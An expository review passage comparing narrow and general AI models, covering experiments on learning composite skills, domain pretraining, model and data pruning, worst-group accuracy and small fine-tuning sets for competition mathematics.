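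One argument for keeping general systems whole is that hospitals sometimes need knowledge of dangerous subjects. A doctor treating a poisoned patient, for example, has to know what the poison does. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly.

Supporters of narrow models object mainly to what trimming leaves behind. Like any denylist, trimming misses unlisted dangers, and the core could still plan, write code and persuade people, all of which a misaligned system could use. Switching a module back on restores its capability, so this protection also depends on the developer keeping control of the network. A thief who copied the complete network could switch the modules back on, although a developer could delete them before publishing a model. Someone would also have to decide which users have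 a legitimate need for a module, and notice when one of them abuses it.

### The questions that divide the positions

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can investigate:

1. **Learnability.** Can a model learn a demanding skill from narrow data alone, or does it need broad training first?
2. **Rare cases.** How much accuracy do models lose on unusual cases when developers cut the number of examples or the range of subjects? Large losses from cutting subjects would favour keeping general systems, and they would count against trimming only if the loss came from removing dangerous subjects.
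3. **Performance on bounded tasks.** Do narrow models match general ones when both do the same job? Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, found that lightly fine-tuned general models often matched specialist medical ones, but those specialists were themselves trained on a wide range of medical data.
4. **Misuse.** Does removing a subject stop attackers, or can they restore it or use another model? The case for trimming depends on this more than on any other question.
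5. **Misalignment.** Are narrow models less likely to act against their users' wishes, or only less able to do harm when they do? Either would favour narrow models over trimmed ones, which keep most of their general abilities.
6. **Cost.** Is it cheaper to build, test and update many narrow models, or to adapt and control one general model? The answer probably depends on how many tasks a user has and how much the work overlaps.

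## Whether a narrow skill can be learned from narrow data

Michaud and colleagues ran the clearest experiment on whether a narrow skill needs broad training. They invented a task in which one hard skill can be built from four easy ones, then trained small networks either on the hard skill alone or on all five together. The networks trained on the hard skill alone never learned it.

### A hard skill made of easy ones

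The task, called compositional multitask sparse parity, amounts to counting 1s. Each example is a string of 0s and 1s. Control bits at the front select some of the task bits that follow. The answer is 1 if the number of 1s among the selected bits is odd, and 0 if it is even.

Suppose there are two control bits and six task bits. The first control bit selects positions 1, 2 and 5, and the second selects positions 3, 4 and 6. If the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1, the answers are:

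| Control bits | Selected task bits | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 1 | all six | 4 | 0 |

An example with one control bit on is "atomic", and one with several on is "composite". The network has to infer from examples which positions each control bit selects. Once it has learned two atomic tasks, it can solve their composite with little extra computation by combining the two answers. For example, two odd counts add up to an even one, so answers of 1 and 1 combine to give 0.

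The main experiment used four control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit selected four task bits, so the composite task depended on 16 of them. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, each from a different random start, on equal numbers of examples of the four atomic tasks and the composite one. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, and most of those needed no more than 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples. Extra practice on the composite task can't explain the difference, because composite examples made up only a fifth of the mixed training.

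The likely explanation is that a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions in a parity task still does no better than guessing, so it gets almost no sign that it is close. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks don't search through these one by one, but the difference roughly indicates how much easier the atomic tasks are. After learning them, a network only has to combine four answers.

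Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than those with one, and widening the single layer until the networks had about the same number of parameters didn't close the gap. This fits this explanation, since the two-layer networks could work out the atomic answers in one layer and combine them in the next. However, even the one-layer networks did far better with the atomic tasks than without them, so combining answers from layer to layer can't be the only reason the atomic tasks help.

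Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is "fairly contrived" and that real tasks may not show such strong effects. Parity is an extreme case. A model that recognises some signs of a tumour will usually do better than one that recognises none, so it can improve gradually without easier tasks to start from.

The "broad" training also covered only five tasks, four of which were parts of the fifth. The result is a good reason to worry that an allowlist will leave out the steps towards a skill, such as dosage arithmetic for a model that checks prescriptions, but it doesn't show that the model needs training on unrelated subjects such as history.

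### Signs of the same effect in language models

Real language models also tend to learn simple skills before the combinations that use them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, saved at many points during pretraining. Some tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or capitalizing a word, and others combined simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the model learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In the other 22, it learned the combined task before at least one part, so the parts were not always prerequisites. These results are evidence only about the order of learning, because the researchers did not remove the simple skills from the training data to see whether the models still learned the combined ones.

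Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models only on games in which neither king was ever in check. When these models first encountered a check, their top-ranked legal reply was the move the human player had chosen in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models with ordinary training. Most of what makes a good reply to check can evidently be learned from other positions.

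The models hadn't learned everything. A similar model, which had seen checks in its data but had not been trained to answer them, put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. When Marosi and Antal restored that training, the model needed less than 1% of the data that a new model needed to reach the same level, or up to 7.5% counting a warm-up phase. They also taught a scrambled version of the rule, which was equally hard for a new model to learn, but the already trained model needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for it as for the true rule. So the models' head start came from knowledge of chess, not merely from a lot of training.

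A 7-billion-parameter language model had a similar head start in learning countries' capitals. When its training left out those answers until late, it needed only 1% to 2% of the usual data to catch up. When they were added earlier, while the model was generally weaker, it didn't reach the target level.

These results suggest that broad training makes a narrow skill much easier to learn. They don't show that broad training is necessary, because Marosi and Antal never trained a model on the withheld skill alone. Because a model trained only on chess is already narrow, the chess results support training a model on the whole of its subject. Only the results on capitals hint at a benefit from training on other subjects.

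Training on one kind of case didn't always improve results on another. Training on about 3,000 replies to checks by knights, which a player can't block, raised the probability the model gave to legal replies to such checks from 57% to 90%. In positions where blocking was the only legal reply, the probability it gave to legal replies fell from 39% to 35%. Similarly, a model that a hospital trained mostly on common presentations of a disease might not improve on uncommon ones.

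### Training on one domain from the start

Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, collected 18.5 billion tokens (fragments of text, often a word or part of one) of bug reports, forum posts and other writing by software developers. They trained new models from scratch on this text and also continued training existing general models of the same design on it. They then tested both groups of models on software-engineering text and on general language.

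Reusing a general model outperformed training from scratch across model families and sizes, usually by a wide margin. Training from scratch was competitive only for small models trained on a lot of text. The extra software-engineering text gave the general models only small, mostly inconclusive gains in that domain, possibly because their earlier training already covered most of what the tests required.

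Peña and Herbold gave domain-only models and reused general models the same amount of new text or the same amount of new computation, but they didn't count the reused models' earlier general training. That comparison is fair for a developer who can download a general model for free. It doesn't show how well a domain-only model would do with as much training in total.

Training from scratch has had some success in medicine. The best-known example is *PubMedBERT*, a model trained only on biomedical text, which Peña and Herbold cite as evidence that training from scratch can be the better choice when domain text is abundant. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), PubMedBERT's developers thought the main weakness of adapted general models was that their vocabulary didn't match medical language. The evidence from French is less favourable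 to this approach. A general French model with further medical training performed competitively with one trained from scratch on medical text, at a fraction of the cost.

A narrow model has had similar success in political science. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (Meher, 2026) compared two models that sort reports of terrorist attacks into nine types. ConfliBERT, which Meher describes as built for the domain from 33 million tokens about armed conflict, was right 79.34% of the time. A newer general model, pretrained on 2 trillion tokens and then fine-tuned on labelled attacks, was right 75.46% of the time. The two were almost equal on bombings and kidnappings but differed on rare types such as hijackings. This suggests that breadth does not always help with rare cases.

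Meher attributes the gap almost entirely to the rare types, but these make up only 1.7% of the labels, so missing them can't by itself explain a gap of nearly four points. The general model may have applied rare labels to ordinary attacks, since Meher's training gave the rarest type 136 times the weight of the most common. If so, a different fine-tuning method might have closed much of the gap.

These small models succeed at a bounded task, reading and classifying text. Together with mammogram readers such as Transpara, they show that narrow data can be enough for useful work. None of them has nearly the range of skills of a modern coding assistant.

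### Sharing the general part of training

If general training helps but every user wants a specialist, developers can do the general training once and then specialize copies of the model. Researchers at Apple tried this in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (Seto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026). They sorted a large collection of web text into 16 clusters by subject. They trained one model on the whole collection, made 16 copies, and trained each copy further on its own cluster. A separate program sent each question to the most suitable copy.

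With 1.3-billion-parameter models, skipping the shared stage gave much worse results than either splitting later or training one model on everything. The specialists may have done worse because they had too little training, rather than because their training was too narrow. The researchers fixed the total training for the whole group at 360 billion tokens, so without a shared stage each of the 16 specialists got only 22.5 billion, while the single general model got all 360 billion.

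Two other results support that reading. Models with only 125 million parameters did best with no shared training, and Seto and colleagues note that these models had plenty of data for their size. The researchers also trained a tiny model to memorise two made-up phone books with random names and numbers. When the total training budget was tight, some shared training helped even if the books had no entries in common. With twice the budget, separate models memorised everything, so shared training saved effort but was not necessary.

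The saving is substantial for larger models. In one set of tests with a budget of 720 billion tokens, the best plan spent 340 billion on shared training. Each specialist then trained on about 24 billion tokens of its own, so more than 90% of its training data was general text. The group scored 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than a single general model of the same size. Splitting is therefore a good way to make better specialists, but those specialists aren't trained on minimal data.

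Developers usually save a small specialist dataset for fine-tuning at the end of training. Another approach, specialised pretraining, also mixes that dataset into the general pretraining text from the start, where it is repeated many times and makes up a few per cent of the total. Tests in 2026 used 200 billion tokens of pretraining and about 300 million tokens each of mathematical proofs, written music and chemistry. After fine-tuning, a 1-billion-parameter model prepared this way predicted proofs better than a 3-billion-parameter model trained on them only during fine-tuning. The method closed 81% of the gap between the two model sizes for music and 23% for chemistry.

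The benefit was generally larger in domains further from ordinary web text, where a general model has less to build on. But at least 95% of the pretraining text was still general, and that text seems to have helped. Models trained only on specialist data soon began to memorise it, while models trained on a mix of specialist and general text could repeat the specialist data dozens of times with less harm. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports a related result for code and mathematics, where small models did better in the domain when some general text stayed in the mix than when they switched entirely to specialist text. A small specialist dataset therefore seems to teach a model more when it is mixed with general text than when it is used alone.

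### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

Michaud and colleagues also tried starting with a general network and making it narrow. Their main method is model pruning, which starts with the parts that have the lowest ablation scores:

score = | average error with the part removed − average error with it in place |

The average covers only examples of the target task. Removing a large model's neurons one at a time would take too long, so for language models all the scores are estimated at once from how sensitive the error is to each parameter.

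Pruning is easier if the network doesn't spread its skills over many neurons. To encourage this, the researchers can first train it on the wanted task with a "group lasso" penalty. For each neuron, they square its weights (the parameters on its connections), add them up and take the square root. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 therefore contributes √(9 + 16) = 5. The penalty is the sum over all neurons, and training minimises

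error + λ × penalty

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty keeps pushing at full strength as a neuron's weights get smaller, so a neuron that does little for the task ends up close to zero and is safe to delete.

After deleting parts of the general network, they usually continue training it on the wanted task to repair the damage, which they call recovery training. They also tested distillation as an alternative, with the general network as the teacher.

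On the parity task, pruning alone often failed to separate skills. The researchers trained networks on two unrelated composite tasks, then deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one. A little more training on the other task often restored some of the lost performance, although this varied a lot between networks. After group-lasso training, they couldn't restore it at any level of pruning.

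They next tested handwritten digit recognition on MNIST, a standard image collection. The narrow task was to recognise even digits only. They started with a network that had two layers of 1,200 neurons and classified 98.7% of all digits correctly, then looked for the smallest network and least data that still gave 97% on even digits. Pruning, with or without the group lasso, beat both distillation and training from scratch because it gave a smaller network with less effort. The other methods couldn't reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but they could with more, so a network can learn even digits without training on odd ones.

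In Michaud and colleagues' language-model experiment, the narrow task was predicting Python code. They deleted parts of Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and trained the rest on Python to recover lost performance. They compared this pruning with training models from scratch and with training new models to imitate a general model eight times as large. For a given model size and amount of Python data, pruning worked much better than either. As in Peña and Herbold's comparison, the data count left out the pruned model's earlier training. The researchers call the finding tentative because they didn't tune the settings for each model size.

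They also found that choosing which parts to delete by score worked better at first than choosing at random, but after enough recovery training, the two methods did about equally well. So there was no obvious set of "non-Python" neurons to remove. In both the digit and Python tests, they measured only the skill they wanted to keep, so we don't know how much narrower the smaller Python model was.

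### Measuring what the smaller model loses

*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) did measure other skills. Jha pruned two recent "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In one of them, a Qwen model with 256 experts per layer, Jha deleted the half that contributed least on a collection of mostly coding examples. The model's score rose from 89.0% to 89.6% on one coding test but fell from 77.2% to 72.8% on another. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2% on code and by 131% on general conversation.

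Choosing experts at random ruined the models. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam (2026) likewise found that choosing neurons carefully consistently worked better than choosing them at random in models for mathematics and code, and that deleting about 10% of the most task-specific neurons destroyed performance. This probably doesn't contradict the Python result, because random deletion caught up in that case only after a good deal of recovery training. Whole experts may also be easier to separate by subject than single neurons.

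Jha's results are more encouraging for people who want to make narrow models, but the best way of choosing experts for one model did badly on the other, so developers would have to test each specialist separately. Perplexity was also a poor guide to how well a model solved problems. A version that kept a quarter of its experts predicted code better than one that kept three-eighths, but solved seven percentage points fewer problems. Michaud and colleagues judged their Python models only by how well they predicted code, so those models might look worse if they had to write working programs.

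A model that is bad at general conversation may still contain dangerous knowledge. To check for this, someone interested in safety would need to try to restore the lost abilities. Jha wanted to save memory and didn't try to restore them.

### Dependence on a general parent

Commercial developers already make small models from larger ones. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral, a French AI company, pruned a general model from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion and trained the result to imitate the original. Mistral repeated both steps on the 14-billion-parameter model to make one with 8 billion, and then on that model to make one with 3 billion.

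The new models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while Qwen 3 used 36 trillion and Llama 3 used 15 trillion. Yet the 14-billion-parameter model almost matched its parent on a broad test of knowledge, scoring 79.4% against 81.0%. The smallest model retained far fewer facts, scoring 59.2% on trivia questions against the parent's 79.3%, but it was slightly better than the parent at mathematics. All three are general models that can handle images and many languages. Their token counts also leave out the parent's training, which they build on, just as small fine-tuning sets work because they build on what a base model has already learned.

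The same steps can produce a narrower model. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes deleting experts from general models and then repairing what remains by training it on translation data. In one version, the original model writes the translations used to train the pruned one. The pruned model then gets both its weights and its training data from the general model, and may also pick up that model's unwanted traits.

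A hospital could use a small specialist model without ever touching the general model it came from, as long as somebody else built that parent and kept it secure. Depending on a parent is a bigger problem for people who want narrow tools instead of AGI, because a ban on developing more capable general models might also limit how good the narrow ones could become. Developers could still make narrow models from the general ones that already exist, and those narrow models may be good enough for many jobs.

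How narrow a strong model can be depends partly on what general models have learned. Michaud and colleagues suggest two possibilities. If a model's intelligence is mostly a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the few they need to a small network. If it comes mainly from a single method of solving problems, a strong narrow model might need that method too, and would then be hard to keep narrow. Jha's coding models fit the first possibility better, since they became much worse at conversation but only slightly worse on one of the coding tests. But writing short programs is a limited test of intelligence.

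### An experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have tested the central question fairly at a realistic scale. To do so, researchers could choose several demanding bounded tasks, such as finding dangerous drug combinations in patient records, and train models of the same design on four kinds of data:

1. Text about the task's own domain and nothing else.
2. The same text plus likely prerequisites, such as plain language, arithmetic and basic biology.
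3. The same text plus general text on unrelated subjects.
4. General text first, followed by pruning or distillation for the task.

Researchers would need to make the comparison twice, once with equal amounts of domain text and once with equal total computation, including the computation used to train any parent model. Otherwise the results would be ambiguous, as in the Apple experiment, where the specialists had both narrower data and less of it. Researchers would also need models of several sizes, up to at least tens of billions of parameters, because training from scratch has looked best for small models and might get steadily worse as they grow. They should test each model on rare cases as well as common ones, and on unrelated skills before and after some retraining.

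If the models trained only on domain text caught up once they had enough of it, general data would be useful but not necessary. If they stayed behind but the models also trained on prerequisites caught up, narrow training could work with a more careful allowlist. The case for depending on general models would be strongest if only the models trained with unrelated text did well and their lead grew with size.

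The main obstacle may be finding enough domain text. Software developers write an enormous amount in public, but after removing code, duplicates and unsuitable material, Peña and Herbold had only about 1/2,000 as much text as Qwen 3 was trained on. Most hospital specialties would have far less.

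## How much training data can be discarded, and which cases suffer

Most hospital specialties have little training data to begin with, but developers can often train on a fraction of a dataset and lose almost no average accuracy, as Liu and Han did with 5% of their retinal scans. Such results come from using fewer examples of the same subjects, and results on rare cases can be much worse even when the average holds steady.

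### How pruning methods score examples

Most pruning methods give every training example a score and keep the examples on one side of a cut-off. Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested five such scores. Three of them rely on a preliminary model that the developer trains on the whole dataset. The error score measures how far this model's probabilities are from the right answer. Suppose a scan could show any of three conditions and the first is correct, so the ideal output is 1, 0, 0. If the model gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is

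√(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.37

If the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the first answer is correct, the error score is about 1.21, which marks the scan as hard. The forgetting score counts how often the model classifies an example correctly and later gets it wrong. The uncertainty score is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers.

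The other two scores measure distance. A pretrained network turns each example into a list of numbers, which places similar examples close together. One score is the example's distance from the centre of its own class. The other is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, and it doesn't need labels because a program groups the examples into clusters by similarity. Unusual scans lie farther from a centre than typical ones.

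The developer has to choose whether to keep hard examples or easy ones. A model that has learned from a thousand ordinary scans gains little from another, which is a reason to keep the hard ones. But the hardest examples include mislabeled scans and anomalies that teach the model nothing useful. Some developers compromise by keeping examples of medium difficulty or by sampling from every level.

Pruning mainly saves computation in later training. It does not reduce the amount of data a hospital has to collect. The first three scores require a model trained on the full labelled dataset, and the distance scores require a network already trained on other data.

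### What random pruning costs

The simplest method is to discard examples at random. Its cost depends on how quickly a model's error falls as the dataset grows. In many tasks, the error roughly follows a power law:

error = c × n^(−0.3)

If a model's error rate is c × n^−0.3, where n is the number of training examples and c is a constant, then keeping a random tenth of the data about doubles the error, because 10^0.3 is almost exactly 2. A model that was wrong 5% of the time would be wrong about 10% of the time, or about 20% with a random hundredth of the data. The exponent varies between tasks, and −0.3 is only an illustration.

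Under the same law, a developer needs ten times as much data to halve the error, which makes large datasets look wasteful. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argued that careful pruning could do better. In their theory, a good enough score for ranking examples could make the error fall exponentially as the pruned dataset grows, with each extra batch of a fixed size cutting the error by the same proportion. In their tests on three image collections, the error fell faster than a power law. They also compared ten scores on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and developed one that takes little compute and needs no labels. Their analysis favoured keeping hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce.

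*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) explains why random choice beat most scoring methods in earlier experiments when developers kept 30% of the data or less. A score cut-off removes every example from some regions of the data, and collecting more doesn't help because the method discards the new examples from those regions too. For two-class problems, Ayed and Hayou proved that if the score uses the labels and the network is large enough, severe pruning by score leaves a gap in performance that no amount of data can close, which does not happen with random pruning.

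In their simulation, discarding 80% of the data reversed the pattern in it. Originally, points in one corner usually had the label 1 and points in the opposite corner usually had the label 0, with some exceptions due to chance. The score favoured the examples that the ideal model got most wrong, so most of the points kept were exceptions. The same thing could happen with medical images if a score favours scans that a radiologist mislabelled.

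Ayed and Hayou propose choosing some of the kept examples at random and giving them extra weight. For example, a developer who keeps 2,000 of 10,000 scans might choose 1,800 by score and 200 at random from the other 8,200. Each random scan then counts 41 times as much in training, because it represents 41 of those 8,200 scans. This closed the gap in the simulation, but Ayed and Hayou don't claim that it always beats random pruning.

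### When hard examples are enough

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, worked out when pruning helps in a simplified setting. Each example is a list of numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is positive. This divides the examples with a flat boundary, and there are three such boundaries in the theory:

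- The true boundary gives the correct answers.
- The generator's boundary supplies the labels in the training data.
- The pruner's boundary determines which examples count as hard, namely those close to it.

The quality of the generator or the pruner is the cosine of the angle between its boundary and the true one, so perfect quality is 1. The angle divided by 180° is the error rate, so a generator whose boundary is 18° off mislabels 10% of the training data.

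When data is plentiful, the pruner is nearly perfect and the developer has already decided what fraction to keep, the best examples to keep depend on the generator. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat proved that the hardest examples are best if the generator is also nearly perfect, and the easiest are best if it is poor. The likely reason is that examples near the boundary between classes show exactly where it is, but only if their labels are right. When the generator's boundary is slightly off, most of its wrong labels are on those same examples.

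The theorem doesn't establish whether to prune at all, so Dohmatob and colleagues tested this by pairing small and large datasets with strong and poor generators. In three of the four combinations, error was lowest when they kept all the data. Pruning helped only when data was abundant and the generator was strong, and in that case a small set of hard examples gave the lowest error.

The pattern was similar on ImageNet, where one model both labeled the images and chose which to keep. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on only 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. In the second case, the results came close to those from training on the correct labels.

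Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, later proved a more striking result for the favourable case. Let N be the quantity of numbers in each example and P the quantity of examples, with P much larger than N. For a linear classifier trained to minimise squared error, the paper's formulas give approximately:

- **Training on everything:** error ≈ 0.24 × √(N/P)
- **Training on the best 2N examples:** error ≈ 0.23 × N/P

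With 40,000 examples of 40 numbers each, training on all of them gives an error of about 0.8%, while training on the best 80 gives about 0.02%. The best 80 form a thin band very close to the boundary but not touching it. Training on the hardest examples instead produces about 15% more errors than training on the best 80, but still far fewer than training on everything.

The proof assumes perfect labels and a pruner that knows the true boundary, but a developer with such a pruner would already have a perfect classifier. Part of the gain also arises because training on squared error makes poor use of abundant data, so a different training objective might achieve some of the improvement without discarding anything. Ayed and Hayou's warning still applies when labels are noisy, since a hard example may be mislabeled.

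When examples are scarce, Dohmatob finds the opposite. It is best to keep about the easiest 54% with a perfect pruner, and everything with an uninformative one. A hospital with a few thousand scans, each containing many thousands of pixels, looks more like this case, although its neural network would not be linear.

### A thousand examples for competition mathematics

The best-known claims that a little data is enough concern language models that solve mathematics problems. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected about 59,000 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each one. They then removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two existing models could solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining questions, covering 50 fields and favouring those that had needed long reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model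 on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on only 817 examples. It scored 57.1% on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat set results from *s1* beside results on harder questions from Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*. All the models started from the same base model, and the test was the 30 questions of AIME 2024:

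| Fine-tuning examples | Score on all 30 questions | Score on 12 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | – | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million | – | 64.9% |

On the full test, 1,000 curated examples seem to beat 59,000. On the hard questions, a million examples more than double the score.

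The first comparison is weaker than it looks. During the test, a program added the word "Wait" whenever the 56.7% model tried to finish, to make it keep thinking. Without this, it scored 50.0%, against 53.3% for the model trained on all 59,000 examples. Each question is worth 3.3 points, so the two models differed by one question. Muennighoff and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for the difference that runs from 13 points in favour of the smaller dataset to 20 points in favour of the larger one. The smaller dataset had a clearer benefit in computing time, since training on it took 7 chip-hours instead of 394.

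Sun and colleagues reran the *s1* model eight times on each question, and it averaged 35.8%. They suggest that published scores are sometimes inflated because they come from a single run. In their own tests, a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples averaged 55.7% over all 30 questions, while a public model trained on a million scored 71.7%. About 14.5 points of that 16-point gap came from the 12 hard questions. On the 14 easier ones, the model trained on 1,000 examples was already right about 95% of the time.

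Some of this contrast arises because Sun and colleagues sorted the questions partly by whether models with little fine-tuning could solve them, so such models were bound to do badly on the hard group. On the four hardest questions, models scored close to zero whether they had trained on 100 examples or a million.

The studies disagree about how much careful selection helps. In *s1*, a model trained on 1,000 random examples scored 36.7%, well below the one trained on the curated set. Sun and colleagues chose 1,000 examples that resembled the hard test questions. Even with that unfair advantage, their model scored only 5 points higher on those questions than one trained on a random set. Increasing the random set from 1,000 to 2,000 examples added about 7 points.

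Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat explain the table with their theory by treating the base model as a strong generator for most of the questions and a poor one for the hard ones. Pruning would then help on most questions and hurt on the hard ones. The theory fits only loosely, because it assumes that the generator labels the training data, while in *s1* Gemini wrote the reasoning, not the base model.

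### What the thousand examples leave out

The fine-tuned model had 32 billion parameters and had already gone through broad pretraining, so none of these results shows that anyone can build a capable model from 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues think the trillions of fragments of text used in pretraining included large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates" an ability the model already had. Ye and colleagues likewise credit the mathematical knowledge in pretrained models, and *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets *s1*'s results the same way.

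Two findings support this explanation. An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the *s1* dataset to be correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned its mathematics from them. Sun and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 examples from a single branch of mathematics. The models trained on algebra, calculus or geometry alone averaged between 51% and 59% on the full test, close to the 55.7% achieved by training on a mixture. The examples seem to have taught the model to reason at length and check its work, whatever the topic.

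That last result dep ​ends on pretraining, so it doesn't show that narrow data is enough. A model fine-tuned only on geometry problems can still answer questions about algebra, and probably about chemistry and history too, because of what it learned in pretraining. To show that a little data is enough, researchers would have to train a new network on the 1,000 examples alone. It would almost certainly fail, since 1,000 worked solutions are too few even to learn English from.

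### Averages that hide the worst group

In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds appear against land. A model can therefore classify most of the photographs correctly by using the background, but it then fails on exceptions such as a duck in a forest. Researchers call the link between bird and background a spurious correlation, because it holds in the training data but not everywhere. Medical data can contain similar links, for example if most of the patients with a disease were scanned on the same machine.

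Dharmasiri and colleagues studied ten datasets with such correlations, including photographs of faces and online comments. They combined their five scores with five ways of choosing examples: the hardest, the easiest, those of medium difficulty, some from every level, or a random selection. As random coresets of Waterbirds shrank, average accuracy stayed high but worst-group accuracy fell substantially. Different methods of choosing a coreset could also give similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy.

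No method was safe everywhere. The researchers kept 40% of each dataset and used the error score to find the hardest and easiest examples. The worst-group accuracies for two of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Hardest 40% | Random 40% | Easiest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.6% | 58.2% | 30.2% |
| Hair colour in photographs of celebrities | 38.3% | 58.9% | 79.0% |

Training on the hardest examples gave a better worst-group result than training on random ones in six of the ten datasets, the same result in one, and a worse one in three. A developer who chose a method because it worked on birds could do serious damage by using it on faces.

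One reason to expect hard examples to help is that they are less biased. Dharmasiri and colleagues measure the bias between a class y and a background a as

P(a | y) / P(a)

If water appears in half of all the photographs but in 95% of the waterbird photographs, the ratio is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. A ratio of 1 means the background doesn't help identify the class. Choosing the hardest examples by the error score usually lowered the highest ratio in the dataset, because birds against unusual backgrounds, such as ducks in forests, are hard to classify.

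Lower bias did not reliably produce a better model, though. Training on hard examples helped the worst group only when the researchers kept more than about 10% of the data for Waterbirds and more than about 40% for online comments. Below those levels, the models did badly on average too. Models trained on very small sets of easy examples often had good average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was well below that of models trained on random sets.

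The researchers then used the group labels to put the same number of examples from each group into every coreset, as far as the data allowed. Choosing the hardest examples within each group still did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. A likely reason is that the hardest examples include mislabelled and very unusual ones. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved worst-group accuracy for some very small coresets, but it was not a general solution.

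All these models had already been trained on large collections of general images or text, so the study can't show how much training data could be discarded when training a model from scratch.

### Counting the rare cases

Random pruning treats every case alike, but it can leave too few examples of rare ones. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans and 50 of them show a rare disease. A random tenth of the scans will contain about 5 of these on average. There is roughly an 11% chance that it will contain 2 or fewer, which is too few for a model to learn much about how the disease varies between patients.

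The effect on average accuracy could be slight. A model trained on all the scans might be wrong about 2% of common cases and 30% of rare ones. If training on a tenth of the data doubled both error rates, as in the power-law example, average accuracy would fall from 97.9% to 95.7%, which many developers would accept. But accuracy on the rare disease would fall from 70% to 40%, so among 50 new patients who have it, the model would miss 30 instead of 15.

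Choosing examples by score may not solve the problem. A method that keeps easy examples will probably discard the rare disease first, because its scans lie far from the centre of the data. Keeping hard examples instead may preserve those scans, but it will also keep mislabelled ones. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the dataset contains 100 mislabelled scans, twice the number showing the rare disease, and a score based on error can't easily separate the two.

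### Giving difficult classes a larger share

The best response to these worries is a method called DRoP, which sets how many examples to keep from each class before choosing which ones. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) first shows how existing methods can fail. One of them keeps the examples on which the preliminary model's confidence varied most during training. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, this method was arguably the best by average accuracy, but when it kept 10% of the data, it removed some classes entirely.

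DRoP trains a preliminary model on everything and measures its accuracy on each class using separate data. It then keeps a larger share of the classes with more errors:

share kept of class k = d × (error on class k) / (average error)

Here d is the share of the whole dataset that the developer wants to keep, and the average weights each class by its size. Suppose the developer wants to keep half of a dataset with two equally large classes, whose error rates are 10% and 30%. The average error is 20%, so DRoP keeps 25% of the easier class and 75% of the harder one. If the formula gives more than 100% for a class, DRoP keeps the whole class and distributes the unused places among the others. It selects examples at random within each class.

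Discarding half of CIFAR-100 with DRoP raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4%, compared with training on the full dataset, while average accuracy fell by less than six points. DRoP also beat one established method that keeps all the data but gives more weight to difficult classes. On Waterbirds, where the researchers applied DRoP to groups instead of classes, it substantially improved worst-group accuracy.

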